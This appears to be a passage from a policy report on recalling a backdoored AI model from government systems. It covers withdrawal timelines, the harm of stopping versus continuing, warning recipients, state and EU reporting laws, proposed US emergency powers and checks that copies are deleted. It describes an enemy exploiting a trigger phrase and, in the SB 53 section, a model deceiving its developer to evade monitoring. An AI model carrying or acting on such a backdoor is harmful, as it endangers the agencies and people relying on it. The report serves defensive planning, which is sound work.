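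| Deployment | Substitute | Find | Replace | Test | Authorize | Path | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | Ready | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 34 |
| Hosted assistant | None | 5 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 69 |
| Classified platform | Ready | 15 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 75 | 99 |
| Classified platform | None | 15 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 210 | 234 |
| Isolated machines | Ready | 60 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 180 | 204 |
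| Isolated machines | None | 60 | 120 | 60 | 120 | 360 | 384 |

The withdrawal takes 204 days if every deployment has a ready substitute and 384 days if none has. The isolated machines finish last in both cases, so replacing the office assistant faster would not shorten the withdrawal. If good records cut the search of the isolated sites from 60 days to 10, the withdrawal would end 50 days sooner. If only the classified platform lacked a substitute, it would finish last, and the withdrawal would take 234 days.

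The estimate is probably optimistic. It treats the 40 isolated sites as one path, but each site can be delayed separately. If each has a 10% chance of a serious delay, and the delays are independent, the chance that all 40 finish on time is about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). The three deployments may also need the same few security reviewers, in which case they would have to wait for each other.

The danger can also end before the withdrawal is complete. The host can switch off the office assistant on the first day, stopping every use, including unlisted ones. Staff then work without it until the substitute is ready. The integrator can do the same on the classified platform. But on the isolated machines, nobody can stop a copy before finding it, so a forgotten copy could keep running until day 64 even if officials ordered an immediate stop. For these machines, faster searching reduces the danger, while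 a ready substitute mainly shortens the interruption.

### Why 90% removed can leave most of the danger

Officials will want to report progress as a percentage, as Michael did with Claude, but the percentage of uses withdrawn can overstate how much the expected harm has fallen. Suppose the government has 100 uses of the faulty model. Ninety are office uses, each with an expected harm of $10,000 a month, and ten are military uses, each with an expected harm of $500,000 a month. The office uses are easier to replace and will probably go first. Once they are gone, officials can report that the withdrawal is 90% complete, although the expected harm has fallen only from $5.9 million to $5 million a month, about 85% of what it was.

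The percentage of copies removed is even less informative when an enemy needs to reach only one. If an enemy has a 20% chance of getting the trigger phrase into each of the 40 isolated sites, it is almost certain to reach at least one. Removing 36 copies, or 90%, lowers that chance only to 59%. A progress report should therefore name each remaining use, the harm it could do and the official who has accepted the risk.

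### Whom to tell, and how much

The developer should send two warnings. The first is short and goes at once to the agencies' recall officers, the host and the integrator. It gives the exact model version, the seriousness of the fault, the shutdown steps and a contact who will answer at night. It leaves out the phrase that triggers the fault, because anyone who learned it could use it against every copy still running.

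The second warning contains the trigger phrase, the evidence and instructions for reproducing the fault, and it goes only to cleared staff who need it. They can search old documents and logs for signs that someone has already used the phrase, and check whether the substitute has the same backdoor. If the developer has cleared employees, they can brief the agency in a secure room. Otherwise the developer has to work through the integrator or the agency's security office. It should settle this before an emergency, since getting a clearance can take longer than the whole withdrawal.

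Other developers may also need a warning. If the backdoor came from poisoned text on the public internet, a rival's model may have learned it too, and that model may be the government's standby. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behavior, according to the office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a cautious company lawyer might delay the warning.

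### When the law requires a report

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

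- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm (the law defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage)
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

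The developer might not have to report this backdoor to California, even though the model runs on military networks. The first three categories of reportable incident don't apply because nobody has been hurt. The fourth excludes deception that appears in a test designed to bring it out, and the developer's researchers may have found the backdoor in such a test.

The law has further limits for government uses. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and the developer. It also gives the state no power to recall a model. However, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, so a promise in that framework to withdraw faulty models would have some legal force. If managers try to suppress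 a dangerous finding, the law protects safety staff who report it to the federal government, provided the staff reasonably believe it reveals a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI lists what a New York report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal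 use of the model. California asks for the same four items. Neither list includes the customers who run the model, so a state office that received a report would not know whom to warn.

California may shorten its deadline. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which his office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would cut the deadline for most incidents to 48 hours and keep it at 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The legislature has not yet acted on them.

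Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU must report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. That duty, too, applies to incidents that have led to harm, so it may not cover a fault found before it causes any. The 24-hour warning in the agencies' own contracts is more useful to them in this case than any of these laws, because it covers defects that have not yet hurt anyone and goes to someone who can switch the model off.

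### Four ways to respond

Once officials have the warning, they can decide for each use whether to stop it at once, restrict what the model may do, have people check its work, or keep the model running until a substitute is ready.

Immediate withdrawal suits the office assistant because its users can write their own emails for a few weeks, and the host can restore access in an hour if the warning turns out to be wrong.

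On the classified platform, officials could start by restricting the model. The integrator can stop it from writing code, taking actions through other tools, or reading documents from outside the government, where an enemy could most easily plant the phrase. The integrator can also block the phrase. But a model with one backdoor may have a second that nobody has found, so blocking the known phrase only gives officials time to remove the model.

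Human checks suit work that can't stop, as long as the checkers look at the original evidence. An officer who sees the targeting tool's ranking first may simply agree with it. A second officer could rank a sample of the targets without seeing the tool's ranking, and a large difference between the two would be a reason to stop using the tool. These checks take time from people who would otherwise help replace the model.

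Keeping the model running unchanged is hard to defend for a backdoor, though it can make sense for an ordinary fault.

Officials can move faster if they already know the effects of a stop. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the compliance blog Bureau of AI, advises organizations to write down how to disable each high-impact system, who can do so, how long that takes and what would break, and then to test the procedure. An agency could record this information during its switching drills.

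### Comparing the harm of stopping and continuing

For the office assistant, officials can compare the two harms in dollars per day. If the assistant saves each of the 2,000 staff 20 minutes a day and their time is worth $60 an hour, a sudden stop costs about $40,000 a day. If there is a 0.5% chance each day that someone exploits the backdoor, and the resulting leak would cost $20 million, continuing has an expected cost of $100,000 a day, two and a half times the cost of stopping.

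The expected losses from stopping the model and from leaving it running both grow with time, so the lack of a substitute doesn't change whether officials should stop it. The daily chance of an attack matters more. Stopping leads to smaller losses if that chance is above 0.2%, though nobody can estimate it precisely. Officials can reverse a mistaken stop but not a leak, which is a reason to stop even when the expected losses look about equal.

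The targeting tool is harder because both choices can kill people. Assume a unit is in combat and returning to manual work would cause one extra death every ten days, because officers would identify threats more slowly. Assume also a 0.2% chance each day that the enemy exploits the backdoor, with 100 deaths if the attack succeeds. Human checks are assumed to catch 80% of such attacks but slow the work enough to cause 0.03 deaths a day.

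| Response | Expected deaths a day from the backdoor | Expected deaths a day from slower work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running unchanged | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Keep running with human checks | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On these assumptions, the unit should keep the tool and check its work, but the advantage over stopping is small. Keeping the tool is better only if the checks catch more than 65% of the attacks. If they caught only half, the total for the second row would be 0.13, and stopping would be better. A commander who has never tested the checks has little basis for choosing, so testing them with planted errors should be one of the first jobs after the warning.

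The answer also depends on what the unit is doing. If it isn't fighting, manual work leads to almost no deaths, and the tool should stop at once. The tool should also stop at once in combat if an approved substitute is already running. A military might therefore stop the tool at 35 of the 40 sites on the first day and keep it, under checks, at the five in combat.

The calculation has a serious weakness because it treats an attack as equally likely every day. An enemy that planted the backdoor would save it for an important battle. If it learned of the recall, it would have reason to use the backdoor before the last copies were gone. Officials who choose a staged withdrawal should therefore keep the list of remaining sites secret and give each site a firm end date. If news of the fault leaks, they should review the decision the same day.

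### Who could order a stop

So far the developer and the agencies have cooperated. If the developer refuses to withdraw the model or disputes the evidence, a government may want to force the withdrawal.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that doesn't comply can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to remove a faulty model from European hospitals and civilian ministries, but not from an army, because the Act excludes military use.

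In the United States, members of Congress have proposed several emergency powers, and none was law in early December 2026:

| Bill | Emergency power over a model | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict it for 45 days provisionally, or 90 days after a written finding | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could halt it | Emergency orders available almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
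| MONITOR Act | The government could block it | Approval required before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security could shut it down or limit its rate of use | Up to $20 million per violation |

The details of the first bill come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office, and the bill's sponsor has since revised it. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The Secretary would also bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. These protections address Anthropic's complaint about Fable, that the government acted on a minor weakness. But a full withdrawal would take an estimated 204 days, and a provisional order followed by a final one would lapse after 135. To cover the full period, the Secretary would have to renew the final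 order at least once, on a new finding.

The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines an incident more broadly than California's law does. Unauthorized changes to a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, so a developer might have to report a backdoor planted by an intruder. The revised bill would add penalties related to near misses, according to Bureau of AI. But the July text, like California's law, excludes risks from lawful federal activity. The government could argue that this exclusion covers a military's use of the faulty model.

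*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and they might find such a backdoor before release. The legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) reserves its emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The danger from a dormant backdoor is serious, but lawyers could argue for weeks over whether it is immediate.

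The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a staged withdrawal. Rep. Lieu's office says responses under the bill would range from slowing a model down to shutting it off, depending on how severe the incident is. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The director could at least tell the department which intelligence work depended on the model.

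All four bills are aimed mainly at developers, but an order to a developer would have no effect at the 40 isolated sites. The military's own commanders have to give the order there, and they can do so today without any new law.

### Checking that the model is gone

An agency that has shut off a model should check whether it is still running, and use several methods because each one misses something.

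Logs of requests to the faulty version are the quickest place to start. But a program that prepares a quarterly report may not appear in a month of logs, so the agency should keep watching for at least a full quarter, well beyond the 20 days in the estimate. It should also compare the logs with the host's bills, because a charge for a model that nobody reports using can reveal a use the agency has missed.

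The agency also needs a written statement from each contractor. A contracts office may report that the company does not use the model only because the office is unaware of it, so the statement is more useful if a named engineer signs it and lists the systems searched, the subcontractors asked and any exceptions.

Administrators can also scan for the model itself, because weights are usually very large files and an exact copy has the same digital fingerprint as the original. A retrained or compressed copy has a different fingerprint, though, and an encrypted backup hides the file. At an isolated site, someone has to search the machines in person.

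The agency can also test a system directly to check whether the faulty model has been replaced. The developer can supply prompts that the faulty version answers differently from other models, and staff can try them on the supposedly updated system. If the old answers come back, someone may have changed the model's name in the menu without replacing the model.

Inspectors can visit sites to check how reliable the reports are. Suppose all 40 isolated sites report that they have deleted the model, but four still hold a forgotten copy. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random have about a 30% chance of missing all four. If they visit 20, the chance falls to about 5%. With so few sites and such a dangerous fault, visiting all of them would be reasonable.

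The deletion certificates should also record who erased each copy and when. Backups need care because an administrator who later restores a machine from an old backup could bring the model back without noticing. The Kill Switch Act would require forensic records after an incident, according to Rep. Lieu's office, so a hurried order to delete everything could destroy evidence the law would require.

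Several signs suggest that a withdrawal has finished only on paper:

- The final list of uses is the same as the first one. A real search nearly always finds something new.
- Most sites report success on the day of the deadline, in the same words.
- Temporary exceptions keep getting renewed, and nobody is working on a replacement.
- The gateway still names the old model as its backup, so requests return to it whenever the new one is overloaded.
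- Staff say their work hasn't changed at all, although the new model should make different mistakes.
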